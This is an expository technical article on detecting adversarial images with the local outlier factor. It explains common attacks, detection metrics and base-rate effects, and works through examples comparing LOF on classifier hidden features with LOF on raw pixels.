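# Detecting adversarial images with the local outlier factor: hidden features compared with pixels

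## Adversarial images, hidden features and how a detector is scored

An adversarial image is an image that somebody has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). In one demonstration, they made barely visible changes to a set of photographs that caused the classifier AlexNet to label every one an ostrich.

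Some researchers have tried to build classifiers that such changes cannot fool, while others leave the classifier as it is and try to detect the altered images. One way to detect them is with the local outlier factor (LOF), a general method for finding data points in unusually sparse surroundings. LOF can be applied to an image's pixels or to the numbers that the classifier computes from those pixels before it produces a label. The argument for using these numbers is that they may reveal a change too small to stand out in the pixels.

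### From pixels to class scores

To a computer, an image is a list of numbers. A colour picture from CIFAR-10, a standard test collection with ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour intensities each, or 3,072 numbers in total. Researchers usually scale these numbers to between 0 and 1. They also often use MNIST, which holds handwritten digits of 784 grey pixels each, and ImageNet, which holds photographs in 1,000 classes. The Inception v3 network takes an ImageNet photograph as an input of 268,203 numbers. The input space consists of the pixel values and any statistics that can be computed from them without the classifier.

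A neural network sends this list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple non-linear function, commonly one that replaces negative values with zero. The last layer produces one number per class, the logits, and a function named softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1. In the notation of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, the whole network is

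$$F = \mathrm{softmax} \circ F_n \circ \dots \circ F_1,$$

and the label is the class with the largest output. The vectors that pass from one layer to the next are the hidden features, and the space they occupy is the latent space.

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the images that most strongly activated a single hidden unit and found that they shared visible traits, such as a round stroke in the lower part of a digit. Images that scored highest along a random direction in the same space also shared traits. They concluded that the space as a whole, rather than its individual units, carries the meaning. This gives some reason to treat hidden features as points with distances and neighbours, as LOF does. But Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that if two images that look identical to a person can end up in different classes,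 then distance between features is a flawed guide to how different the images look. This flaw can help a detector, which is meant to find images whose features have changed without a visible change in the image.

### The size of a perturbation

An attack changes a clean image $x$ into $x + \delta$, where $\delta$ is the adversarial perturbation. Many attacks keep the size of $\delta$ below a budget $\epsilon$. The two most common measures of size are the $L_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single value, and the $L_2$ norm, which is the Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squared changes).

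Two changes to an image can have almost the same $L_2$ size but very different $L_\infty$ sizes. If an attacker shifts each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, which is eight steps on the usual 256-step brightness scale, the $L_\infty$ size is 0.03 and the $L_2$ size is about 1.74. If the attacker instead turns one black pixel white and changes nothing else, the $L_2$ size is 1.73, but the $L_\infty$ size is 1, the largest possible. A third measure, $L_0$, counts the altered pixels, which is 1,024 in the first case and one in the second.

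Goodfellow and colleagues explained why a faint change to an image can have a large effect. A unit with weights $w$ responds to the altered image $x + \delta$ with $w^\top x + w^\top \delta$. If the attacker gives each element of $\delta$ the size $\epsilon$ and the sign of the matching weight, the response grows by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average magnitude of a weight. The shift in the response therefore grows in proportion to the number of pixels, even though the $L_\infty$ size of the change stays at $\epsilon$. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, because its expected product with any fixed set of weights is zero.

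### Six attacks and where they stop

Two of the attacks that recur in detection experiments push as far as the budget allows. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, works out for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the classifier's loss, the measure of error used in training. It then moves all of them by the full $\epsilon$ in a single step:

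$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big).$$

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) studied a form of projected gradient descent (PGD) that starts from a random point within the budget and takes many smaller steps of this kind, moving the image back within the budget whenever a step takes it outside. The steps raise the loss until it levels off, so the image can end up well inside the region the model assigns to a wrong class.

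Minimal-perturbation attacks look for the smallest change that flips the label. DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), treats the classifier as linear around the current image, steps to the nearest class boundary by the shortest route in $L_2$, and repeats until the label changes. A final stretch of 2% carries the image across. The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the size of the perturbation plus a weighted penalty, which in the $L_2$ version is

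$$f(x') = \max\big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\big),$$

where $Z$ stands for the logits and $t$ for the class the attacker wants. With the confidence parameter $\kappa$ at 0, Carlini and Wagner's usual setting, the penalty stops falling once class $t$ draws level with its closest rival; a larger $\kappa$ drives the image further in, so "Carlini-Wagner" describes a minimal attack only when $\kappa$ is zero or small.

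An attack's aim affects how long its perturbations are. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set FGSM's budget to the smallest value that fooled the classifier on 90% of images, and its perturbations were still four to five times as long as DeepFool's on CIFAR-10 and 13 to 25 times as long on ImageNet.

The remaining two attacks need only the network's class scores, and neither fits the division neatly. Square, by Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), recolours square patches at random positions and keeps each change that brings the classifier closer to an error. Each trial uses nearly the whole perturbation budget, but the attack stops as soon as the label changes, so its images can be far from the original in pixels and only just over the decision boundary. OnePixel, by Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), changes a single pixel by any amount, choosing its position and colour by an evolutionary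 search over 400 candidates at a time. In the original tests, it stopped on CIFAR-10 when the wrong class passed 50% probability and on ImageNet when the true class fell below 5%.

### Detecting an attack and withstanding it

In their review, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021) separate defences, which try to label an altered image correctly, from detectors, which only have to flag it. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that in one important sense detection is no easier than correct labelling.

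Tramèr treats a classifier and its detector as one system that may either name a class or reject the input. The system is robust on a clean image $x$ at distance $\epsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every altered version within $\epsilon$, either rejects it or still labels it correctly. Such a system can be turned into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at $\epsilon/2$. When the system rejects an input $\hat{x}$, the new classifier searches all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the system accepts, and outputs that image's label. If $\hat{x}$ lies within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$, the search must succeed, because $x$ itself is in range. Any image it finds lies within $\epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$ of $x$, where the system labels every accepted image correctly.

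The search is far too slow to use in practice, but it is a good way to test whether a detector's claimed robustness is plausible. A detector with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 would imply a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, but the best classifier trained without extra data had reached only about 79%. Tramèr applied the test to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known at the time.

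The proof covers every possible perturbation within the budget. Most detection figures are instead counts of the images a detector caught from a few particular attacks. Even a correct count doesn't show how the detector would perform against a better-aimed attack, so it matters what the attacker knew.

An oblivious attacker targets the classifier without taking the detector into account. An adaptive attacker knows of the detector and tries to fool both together. Aldahdooh and colleagues describe an intermediate case, in which the attacker knows the type of detector and the features it uses but has neither its trained form nor its training data, and must build an approximation. These categories describe what the attacker knows about the detector, which is separate from access to the classifier. Papers call an attack "white-box" when the attacker has the classifier's weights, as DeepFool and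 PGD normally require, but that attacker may still be oblivious to the detector.

### What the scores measure

A detector like LOF gives each image a score and flags the image as adversarial if the score is above a chosen threshold. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of adversarial images it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean images it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

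The AUROC doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false positive rate over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random adversarial image scores higher than a random clean one, which is 50% for a detector that guesses. For example, if three clean images score 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4 and two adversarial images score 1.2 and 1.6, the adversarial image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%.

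AUROC also counts thresholds that nobody would use, so two detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at a practical threshold. One detector might rank 80% of adversarial images above every clean one but be unable to tell the rest from clean images. Another might rank every adversarial image above 80% of the clean ones but be unable to tell adversarial images from the remaining 20%. Both have an AUROC of 90%, but with the threshold set to allow 5% false positives, the first catches 81% of attacks and the second 25%. For this reason, many papers report the detection rate at a fixed false positive rate, often 5%. The meaning of these rates depends on which class a paper counts as positive. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), for instance, counts normal images as positives, so a "95% true positive rate" there means that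 5% of normal images trigger false alarms.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of clean images that the detector does not flag. A detector with a 98% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate has a balanced accuracy of 96.5%. This measure weights adversarial and clean images equally, which suits a test set that is half adversarial but is badly misleading for a system that is rarely attacked.

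Suppose that 1 input in 1,000 is adversarial and a million inputs arrive. The same detector catches 980 of the 1,000 attacks. It also flags 5% of the 999,000 clean images, which is 49,950 false alarms. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is then

$$\frac{980}{980 + 49{,}950} \approx 1.9\%.$$

On a test set split evenly between clean and adversarial images, the same detector would have a precision of 95%. If only 1 in 1,000 images were adversarial, the engineer would have to cut the false positive rate from 5% to about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be correct.

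People consistently get this wrong, a mistake psychologists call base-rate neglect. *Base rate neglect in computer science education* (2022) discusses a medical test with the same prevalence and false positive rate. In computer security, the warning goes back at least to Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper on intrusion detection. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) revisits that paper and finds that the field still has no clear idea of how low a "low" false alarm rate must be. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) advises researchers to report precision and to draw curves only up to tolerable false positive rates. The figure of 1 in 1,000 is only an illustration, since attackers decide how often they attack. A false alarm does little harm if it merely sends the image to a second check, but a 5% false positive rate is very high if each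 false alarm stops a car or locks out a customer.

### The question

Matsumura, Tarutani and Miyaji (2026), in *Adversarial Defense Using Latent Anomaly Detection and Image Purification*, make a recent case for looking inside a network. They argue that an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, can reproduce an adversarial image with little error even when the image lies far from normal data in the compressed latent space. Their detector measures distance to the centre of each class. LOF compares how sparse the surroundings of an image are with those of its nearest neighbours in a reference set of clean examples. It needs no autoencoder, since any classifier already supplies hidden features. If the argument holds for LOF, it should catch more attacks when it runs on hidden features than when it runs on pixels, at the same false positive rate. The question is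 whether it does, and against which attackers.

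## How the local outlier factor scores an image

*LOF*, a 2000 paper by Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, proposed the local outlier factor for finding unusual records in databases. The method gives each data point a number instead of a yes-or-no label, based only on the point's surroundings. One of the paper's tests used the position, games played and goals per game of the 375 players in the German football league's 1998/99 season. The goalkeeper Hans-Jörg Butt ranked third among the outliers because he had scored seven goals, which would be unremarkable for a forward, while no other goalkeeper had scored any.

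Earlier methods judged every point in a dataset by the same standard. Under one such rule, a point was an outlier if at least a chosen share of all points lay more than a chosen distance from it. Breunig and colleagues showed the weakness of this rule with a drawing of 502 points: 400 in a loose cluster, 100 in a tight one, and two strays. One stray lies just outside the tight cluster, at a distance smaller than the usual gap between points in the loose cluster. Any setting of the rule that flags this stray also flags many ordinary points in the loose cluster. A classifier's hidden features could easily have the same structure, since photographs of some classes vary more than photographs of others.

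### The definitions, with a worked example

Suppose there are eight reference points on a line, with a dense cluster at 0, 1, 2 and 3 and a sparse cluster at 100, 110, 120 and 130. Each point represents the hidden features of one clean image, reduced to a single number. The number of neighbours, k, is 2.

The **k-distance** of a reference point $o$, written $d_k(o)$, is the distance from $o$ to its k-th nearest neighbour, not counting $o$ itself. The neighbourhood $N_k(o)$ contains every point within that distance, which can be more than k points if there are ties. The k-distances are 2, 1, 1 and 2 in the dense cluster and 20, 10, 10 and 20 in the sparse cluster.

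The **reachability distance** of a point $p$ from a neighbour $o$ is the true distance between them, but never less than the k-distance of $o$:

$$\mathrm{reach}_k(p, o) = \max\{d_k(o),\; d(p, o)\}.$$

Breunig and colleagues added this floor to smooth out chance fluctuations in the distances between very close points. A larger k smooths them more. Reachability distance is not symmetric. The reachability distance of 130 from 120 is 10, but that of 120 from 130 is 20, because 130 is at the edge of the cluster and has a larger k-distance.

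The **local reachability density** (LRD) of $p$ is the inverse of its average reachability distance to its neighbours:

$$\mathrm{LRD}_k(p) = \left(\frac{1}{|N_k(p)|}\sum_{o \in N_k(p)} \mathrm{reach}_k(p, o)\right)^{-1}.$$

The point at 0 has neighbours at 1 and 2, with reachability distances of 1 and 2. The average is 1.5, so the LRD is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. The other three points in the dense cluster have the same LRD. Distances in the sparse cluster are ten times as long, so its four points all have an LRD of 1/15, or about 0.067. If all distances double, the LRD halves, whatever the number of dimensions, so despite its name it is not a density in the sense of points per unit of volume.

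The **local outlier factor** is the average LRD of a point's neighbours divided by its own LRD:

$$\mathrm{LOF}_k(p) = \frac{1}{|N_k(p)|}\sum_{o \in N_k(p)} \frac{\mathrm{LRD}_k(o)}{\mathrm{LRD}_k(p)}.$$

A score near 1 means the point's surroundings are about as dense as those of its neighbours, and a score well above 1 means the point's surroundings are much sparser. All eight reference points score exactly 1, although one cluster is ten times as spread out as the other.

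Now let a new image arrive with its features at 6. Its nearest neighbours are 3 and 2, at distances of 3 and 4. Both distances exceed the neighbours' k-distances, so the floor has no effect. The average is 3.5, the LRD is 1/3.5, and

$$\mathrm{LOF}(6) = \frac{1/1.5}{1/3.5} = \frac{3.5}{1.5} \approx 2.33.$$

Another image has its features at 133, which is also 3 away from the nearest cluster. Its neighbours are 130 and 120, at true distances of 3 and 13. The k-distance of 130 raises the first distance to 20, so the average is 16.5 and the score is 16.5/15 = 1.1. The gap of 3 that is large beside the dense cluster is trivial beside this sparse one. The floor also prevents a misleading score here. With plain distances throughout, the image would score 0.67, as if it were in a denser place than its neighbours, even though it lies outside the cluster.

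A third image has features at 1.5, in the middle of the dense cluster. Its neighbours, 1 and 2, are each 0.5 away, but the floor raises both distances to 1. Its score is 1/1.5, or about 0.67, which is lower than that of any reference point. If this image began at 110 and an attack moved it to 1.5, LOF would rate it as normal, because the score depends on whether clean images lie close around it, not on whether they belong to the right class.

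Some evidence suggests that attacks move images in this direction. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) took a few MNIST digits and estimated densities in the last hidden layer at successive steps of an iterated FGSM attack. The density of the correct class around the image fell while that of the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed at about the step where the label changed. Feinman and colleagues expected such images to end up near the wrong class but not quite inside it, though they accepted that a density score may fail on an image that gets very close.

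Breunig and colleagues also proved limits on the score. LOF is at least the point's smallest reachability distance divided by the largest one among its neighbours, and at most the point's largest divided by the neighbours' smallest. For the point at 6, the limits are 3/2 = 1.5 and 4/1 = 4. An altered image can therefore score above 2 only if at least one of its reachability distances is more than twice the smallest one among its neighbours. Only relative distances affect the score, so multiplying every feature by 1,000 would leave every score unchanged.

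### From a score to a detector

Breunig and colleagues designed LOF to rank the points already in a dataset. A detector has to score images that arrive later. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2021), in *Why Out-of-distribution Detection in CNNs Does Not Like Mahalanobis*, describe the necessary change, which is to compute the densities of the training data once and keep them. The full procedure is:

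1. Run clean training images through the classifier and record the activations of a chosen layer. In a convolutional network, a layer's output is a grid of positions with several channels at each position. Walkowiak, Szyc and Maciejewski (2023), in *Combining Outlierness Scores and Feature Extraction Techniques*, describe the standard way to shorten it, global average pooling, which replaces each channel with its average over the grid.
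2. Store the resulting vectors as the reference set. For each one, find its k nearest neighbours among the others, then compute and store its k-distance and LRD.
3. For a new image, compute the same layer's vector and find its k nearest neighbours in the reference set. Use their stored k-distances to get the reachability distances, and from these the LRD and the LOF of the new image.
4. Flag the image if its LOF is above the threshold.

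Replacing the activations in the first step with pixels or image statistics turns the procedure into an input-space detector. Similarly, in the original LOF paper, Breunig and colleagues ran LOF on colour histograms of television stills, with 64 numbers per picture. They found clusters, such as shots of a tennis match, and outliers with scores up to 7.

The user must choose k and the threshold. Szyc and colleagues used k = 20, the default in the software they used, and found that the choice made little difference on their large datasets. No threshold suits every dataset. The most unusual football player in one dataset scored only 1.87, while the top score in a set of ice hockey statistics was 6.0. One solution is to set the threshold using clean data, as Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) did for a related detector in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*. They typically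 chose the value that lets 95% of normal images pass, which sets the false positive rate at about 5% and requires no examples of attacks.

The clean images used to set the threshold must not come from the reference set. *Novelty and Outlier Detection*, in the user guide for the Python library scikit-learn, warns that scoring reference points as if they were new gives wrong results. The results are wrong because each point then counts as its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero. In the worked example, the reference point at 1 would score 0.89 instead of 1. A threshold based on such scores would tend to be too low, so the detector would flag too many clean images.

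scikit-learn calls the scoring of new points against clean data *novelty detection*, and the search for odd points within a mixed dataset *outlier detection*. The two can give opposite answers about the same images. Suppose that four adversarial images have their features at 6.0, 6.1, 6.2 and 6.3. Scored one by one against the eight clean points, they get between 2.33 and 2.53. If somebody instead adds all four to the dataset and runs LOF on the twelve points together, the four become one another's neighbours. They form a small, tight cluster of their own, and each scores exactly 1. An adversarial detector should therefore use novelty detection, with a reference set that contains no adversarial images.

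Duplicates in the reference set can also make scores infinite. If a clean image has at least k exact copies there, its reachability distances to them are all zero, so its LRD is infinite. Any different image that has it as a neighbour then gets an infinite score. Breunig and colleagues suggest counting only neighbours at distinct positions.

Some implementations reverse the sign, so that lower values are more suspicious. Walkowiak and colleagues do this and give −1 as the highest possible value, but that is only approximately right, because the point at 1.5 would score higher, at −0.67.

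### All classes or only the predicted class

The steps above produce a pooled score by comparing a new image with clean images of every class. A class-conditional score uses only clean images of the class that the classifier predicted, which is the wrong class for a successful adversarial image. Such an image gets a low class-conditional score only if it resembles clean images of that wrong class, whereas resembling clean images of any class is enough for a low pooled score.

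Suppose the dense cluster consists of cats and the sparse one of dogs, and the classifier labels an image at 1.5 as a dog. The pooled score is 0.67. The class-conditional score uses only the dogs. The two nearest are at 100 and 110, so the average reachability distance is 103.5 and the score is 103.5/15 = 6.9. This high score shows that the image's features do not match its label.

This kind of mismatch is most likely in the earlier layers, where much of the computation that determines the label is still to come. In the last hidden layer, the class scores are computed directly from the features, so an image whose features lie among those of cats will usually also get the label "cat", and both versions then give 0.67. Class-conditional scoring therefore does not help against an attack that moves an image's features fully into the wrong class.

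The choice also affects images that lie between classes. A point at 51.5 is equally far from the nearest cat and the nearest dog. Its pooled score is 17.8, because one neighbour comes from each cluster. It scores 32.7 against the cats alone and 3.6 against the dogs alone. If all classes share one threshold, an attacker can therefore place an image farther from a class's clean images without detection when those images are widely spread.

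Szyc and colleagues compared LOF_D, their class-conditional version, with pooled LOF at detecting images from unfamiliar datasets, not adversarial images. With ResNet-101, a common image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on the similar images of CIFAR-100, LOF_D raised the AUROC from 92.4% to 93.2%. On ImageNet, with photographs from classes the network had not learned, it lowered the AUROC from 94.2% to 92.3%, and from 98.1% to 95.4% with a different network, EfficientNet-B3. LOF_D also replaces Euclidean distance with the angle between feature vectors, so these figures don't isolate the effect of using one class.

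### Rival scores

Several other detectors score hidden features by comparing them with clean examples. The table shows three of them applied to the worked example, with a new point added at 125. This point lies between two members of the sparse cluster and represents an ordinary clean image.

| Position of the new image | LOF | Distance to 2nd neighbour | Kernel density (σ = 2) | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
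|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, inside the dense cluster | 0.67 | 0.5 | 3.02 | 0.00 |
| 6, just outside the dense cluster | 2.33 | 4 | 0.126 | 0.32 |
| 125, inside the sparse cluster | 1.00 | 5 | 0.004 | 1.58 |
| 133, just outside the sparse cluster | 1.10 | 13 | 0.105 | 5.13 |

High values are suspicious in every column except kernel density, where low values are. Only LOF gives the point at 6 a more suspicious score than the ordinary point at 125.

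The **k-nearest-neighbour distance** is the distance from the new image's features to the k-th nearest reference point. Sun and colleagues first divide every feature vector by its own length. The score doesn't correct for local density, which is why 125 looks worse than 6. LOF does, but the correction doesn't always help. Sun and colleagues compared the two scores on images from other datasets, using the same features from a CIFAR-10 network. With thresholds that accepted 95% of normal images, LOF accepted 40% of the images from other datasets and nearest-neighbour distance accepted 11%. They had trained the network to pack each class tightly, which may have left fewer differences in density for LOF to correct.

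**Kernel density**, in the version by Feinman and colleagues, adds up a contribution from every training image of the predicted class $t$, and the contribution shrinks quickly with distance:

$$\hat{K}(x) = \sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x) - \phi(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\phi$ stands for the activations of the last hidden layer. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how far each contribution reaches. If it is too small, the estimate has gaps between training images, and if it is too large, it blurs real structure. A bandwidth of 2 suits the dense cluster in the example but is far too small for the sparse one, so the ordinary point at 125 seems to lie in empty space.

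**Mahalanobis distance** measures how far an image is from the average of a class, in units of the spread of the data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean $\mu_c$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes, and take the distance to the closest class:

$$\min_c\, (f(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x) - \mu_c).$$

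The error in the table comes from the shared covariance, which averages a narrow class with a wide one. Walkowiak and colleagues give each class its own covariance. In the example, this would correct the error by raising the score of the point at 6 to 16.2 and lowering that of the point at 125 to 0.8. But a covariance matrix for 2,048 features has about 2.1 million separate entries, and Szyc and colleagues point out that there are often only 1,000 to 2,000 images per class to estimate it from. In their simulation with 1,000 dimensions and 1,000 points per class, Mahalanobis distance did no better than chance, while LOF kept an AUROC above 80%.

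**Local intrinsic dimensionality** (LID) measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from the image. If $r_i$ is the distance to the i-th neighbour, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}} = \frac{k}{\ln(r_k/r_1) + \ln(r_k/r_2) + \dots + \ln(r_k/r_k)}.$$

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is high when most of a point's k nearest neighbours are almost as far away as the kth. Like LOF, it depends only on ratios of distances, but it does not compare the point's surroundings with those of its neighbours. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which LID distinguishes a normal point from an adversarial one, although both have the same kernel density and the same average distance to their 50 nearest neighbours. The normal point has an LID of 1.53 and the adversarial one 4.36. The paper's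 detector combines the LID values from all layers using a classifier trained on adversarial examples, so it needs sample attacks in advance, whereas a LOF threshold does not.

### Time and memory

Most of LOF's computing time goes to finding neighbours. To prepare the reference set, the detector must find the k nearest neighbours of each of the set's n points. Breunig and colleagues give the total time as proportional to n for data with very few dimensions, to n log n where a search index works well, and to n² where the program has to compare every pair. Their index worked very well in two and five dimensions but was losing its advantage at 10 and 20. The hidden features in these experiments have between 512 and 2,048 dimensions, so an exact search generally has to compare every pair. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that is about 1.25 billion distances, but the detector computes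 them only once.

The detector has to store the feature vector, k-distance and LRD of each reference image. At four bytes per number, 50,000 vectors of 512 features take up about 100 megabytes. Vectors of 2,048 features for the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet take up about 10.5 gigabytes. Pixels would take up more space, because a CIFAR-10 image has six times as many pixel values as it has features here, and an input to Inception v3 has about 130 times as many values as a vector of 2,048 features. Computing each distance from pixels would also take longer, by roughly the same factor.

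Scoring a new image takes one search through the reference set and a little arithmetic on the k neighbours it finds. Sun and colleagues didn't time LOF, but they timed the same kind of search on ImageNet, using software built for fast neighbour search. Classification and detection together took 10.3 milliseconds per image, compared with 7.0 for methods that use only the classifier's output and 35.8 for Mahalanobis distance.

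A smaller reference set makes the search faster. When Sun and colleagues kept a random 1% of the training images and reduced k from 1,000 to 10, the time fell to 7.0 milliseconds and detection accuracy hardly changed. Reducing k in the same proportion would be important for LOF. If k stays fixed while the reference set shrinks, the gaps between clean images widen but an outlier's distance from them changes little, so its score falls. Ma and colleagues reduced the computation for LID even further by comparing each image with a random batch of only 100 clean ones. Class-conditional scoring also shortens the search, because the detector searches only one class. According to Szyc and colleagues, this makes the search faster by a factor of at least the number of classes, which is ten for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for the whole of ImageNet.

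## The geometric argument for hidden features, and where it breaks

The case for applying LOF to hidden features instead of pixels rests on four premises:

1. A small perturbation barely changes an image's distances to other images in pixels.
2. The network amplifies the perturbation on its way through the layers.
3. The amplified change carries the image's features to a place where clean features are rare.
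4. LOF therefore gives the image a high score.

Wójcik, Morawiecki and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders*, used most of this reasoning to support a different detector. It trains a separate autoencoder on the features of clean images at each of several layers, then measures how badly each autoencoder reconstructs the features of a new image. They expected adversarial images to leave the region that clean data occupy, and to do so more clearly in the hidden layers than in the pixels. For raw pixels, the first premise follows from a short calculation. Whether the second and third hold depends on the network and the attack, and the third is false for some attacks.

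### Why pixel distances hardly change

The LOF of a new image equals the average density (LRD) of its k neighbours multiplied by its average reachability distance to them. Let $R$ stand for that average distance. The detector computes the neighbours' densities in advance, so as long as the image keeps the same neighbours, its score is proportional to $R$. Suppose an attacker adds a perturbation of $L_2$ size $d$. By the triangle inequality, the distance to each neighbour grows by at most $d$, and the floor in the reachability distance can only reduce that growth. It follows that

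$$\frac{\mathrm{LOF}(x+\delta)}{\mathrm{LOF}(x)} \le \frac{R+d}{R} = 1 + \frac{d}{R}.$$

On a CIFAR-10 image, an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 limits $d$ to 1.74. A figure for $R$ comes from research on privacy. Maciazek and Allison (2025), in *Vulnerability of Transfer-Learned Neural Networks to Data Reconstruction Attacks in Small-Data Regime*, needed to know how close two different CIFAR-10 images usually are. They split the dataset in two and found, for each image in one part, the closest image in the other. The squared difference per pixel value averaged 0.1284 on a scale from −1 to 1. On a scale from 0 to 1 every difference is half as large, so the typical (root-mean-square) distance is

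$$\sqrt{3072 \times 0.1284 / 4} \approx 9.9.$$

The average reachability distance to k neighbours is at least the distance to the nearest one. For an image at this typical distance, the attack can therefore raise the score by at most 1.74/9.9, or about 18%.

The increase reaches 18% only if the perturbation points directly away from all the neighbours at once. If the perturbation is at right angles to those directions, Pythagoras' theorem gives a new distance of $\sqrt{9.9^2 + 1.74^2} \approx 10.05$, an increase of only 1.5%. An oblivious attacker chooses the perturbation for its effect on the classifier, so the true increase is probably closer to 1.5%. Whether an increase that small matters depends on how much clean scores vary. If the threshold is 1.2, it pushes an image over only if the image already scored above 1.18.

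The limit is looser for some images, such as a plain picture with little detail, which may have much closer neighbours. At $R = 4$ the limit is 44%. A change of neighbours can also break the limit. In the example, the clean points are at 0, 1, 2 and 3 and at 100, 110, 120 and 130. An image at 51.5 has one neighbour in each cluster and scores 17.8. At 50.9, both neighbours are in the dense cluster and the score jumps to 32.3, although the average distance has changed by less than 1%. A jump this large requires an image between clusters of very different densities.

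*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports that the two closest CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are 0.212 apart in $L_\infty$, nearly seven times the usual attack budget of 0.031. In SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the smallest gap is 0.094 once three faulty images are left out. An attacker with this budget therefore cannot turn one training image into another with a different label. If an attacked image's features still end up among those of another class, the network has moved them there.

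This applies only to distances between images measured in raw pixels. Statistics computed from the pixels can be much more sensitive. For example, two neighbouring pixels in a patch of clear sky might be equally bright. If FGSM raises one by 8/255 and lowers the other by the same amount, they will differ by 16/255. A detector that measures differences between neighbouring pixels could flag the image even though its distances to other images have hardly changed. The first premise is therefore an argument against pixel LOF, but gives little reason to doubt input-space detectors in general.

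### How far the features move

A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if the distance between two outputs is never more than $L$ times the distance between the inputs. When one layer follows another, the constants multiply. The features $\phi$ after $n$ layers therefore satisfy

$$\|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi(x)\| \le L_1 L_2 \cdots L_n \, \|\delta\|.$$

If ten layers each have a constant of 2, a perturbation could grow by a factor of up to 1,024. Wójcik and colleagues argue that the constants exceed 1 in practice, so a small change in the input may become a very large one in the last layers.

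The product of the layers' constants is only an upper limit on the constant of the whole network. For example, if one layer stretches its input tenfold horizontally and shrinks it tenfold vertically, and the next layer does the reverse, each has a constant of 10 and the product is 100, but the two layers together return every input unchanged. Wójcik and colleagues assume that in high-dimensional networks the product is usually close to the true constant. Even if they are right, only perturbations in certain directions grow that much.

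Attackers search for those directions. *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared PGD perturbations with random noise of similar size on CIFAR-10 classifiers. The noise hardly disturbed the clusters that the training images formed in the last hidden layer, but the PGD perturbations moved the images completely out of their own classes' clusters.

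A successful attack also has to produce some minimum shift in the last hidden layer. Suppose that the attack changes the label from $y$ to $t$ and the features from $h$ to $h'$. If the logit of $y$ was originally higher than that of $t$ by a margin $m$, then

$$\|h' - h\| \ge \frac{m}{\|w_y - w_t\|},$$

where $w_y$ and $w_t$ are the weights that the final layer uses for the two classes. The minimum is small for an image that the classifier had nearly mislabelled anyway, and a minimal-perturbation attack has little reason to go far beyond it.

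For LOF, the size of the feature shift matters only relative to the distances between clean features. The limit derived for pixels also holds in the latent space, with the feature shift replacing $d$ and the average reachability distance between features replacing $R$. If the neighbours stay the same, an attack can double an image's score only by moving its features at least that average distance.

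Measured shifts tend to grow with depth, though unevenly. *Deviations in Representations Induced by Adversarial Attacks* (2022) measured the normalised distance between clean images and their attacked versions at a series of layers. Under three attacks, the distance mostly increased from layer to layer. *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks Using Random Forests* (2019) measured the relative distance for 1,000 images under the Carlini-Wagner attack. In AlexNet and VGG-16, another early image classifier, this distance grew slowly in the first layers and the last few, and faster in some of the layers between.

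The shift is not always largest in the last hidden layer, and the way a network is trained can change where it is largest. In ResNet-50 classifiers trained normally on CIFAR-10, FGSM perturbations of $L_2$ size 5 caused the largest normalised distance at the fourth and last block of layers and the smallest in the pixels. In versions also trained on FGSM images, the early layers were the most sensitive, with an average distance of 0.66 after the first block and 0.48 after the fourth. The 95% confidence intervals from five runs, ±0.14 and ±0.13, overlap, so this reversal is not certain. On STL-10, a set of somewhat larger photographs, the distances seemed to fall in the last layers.

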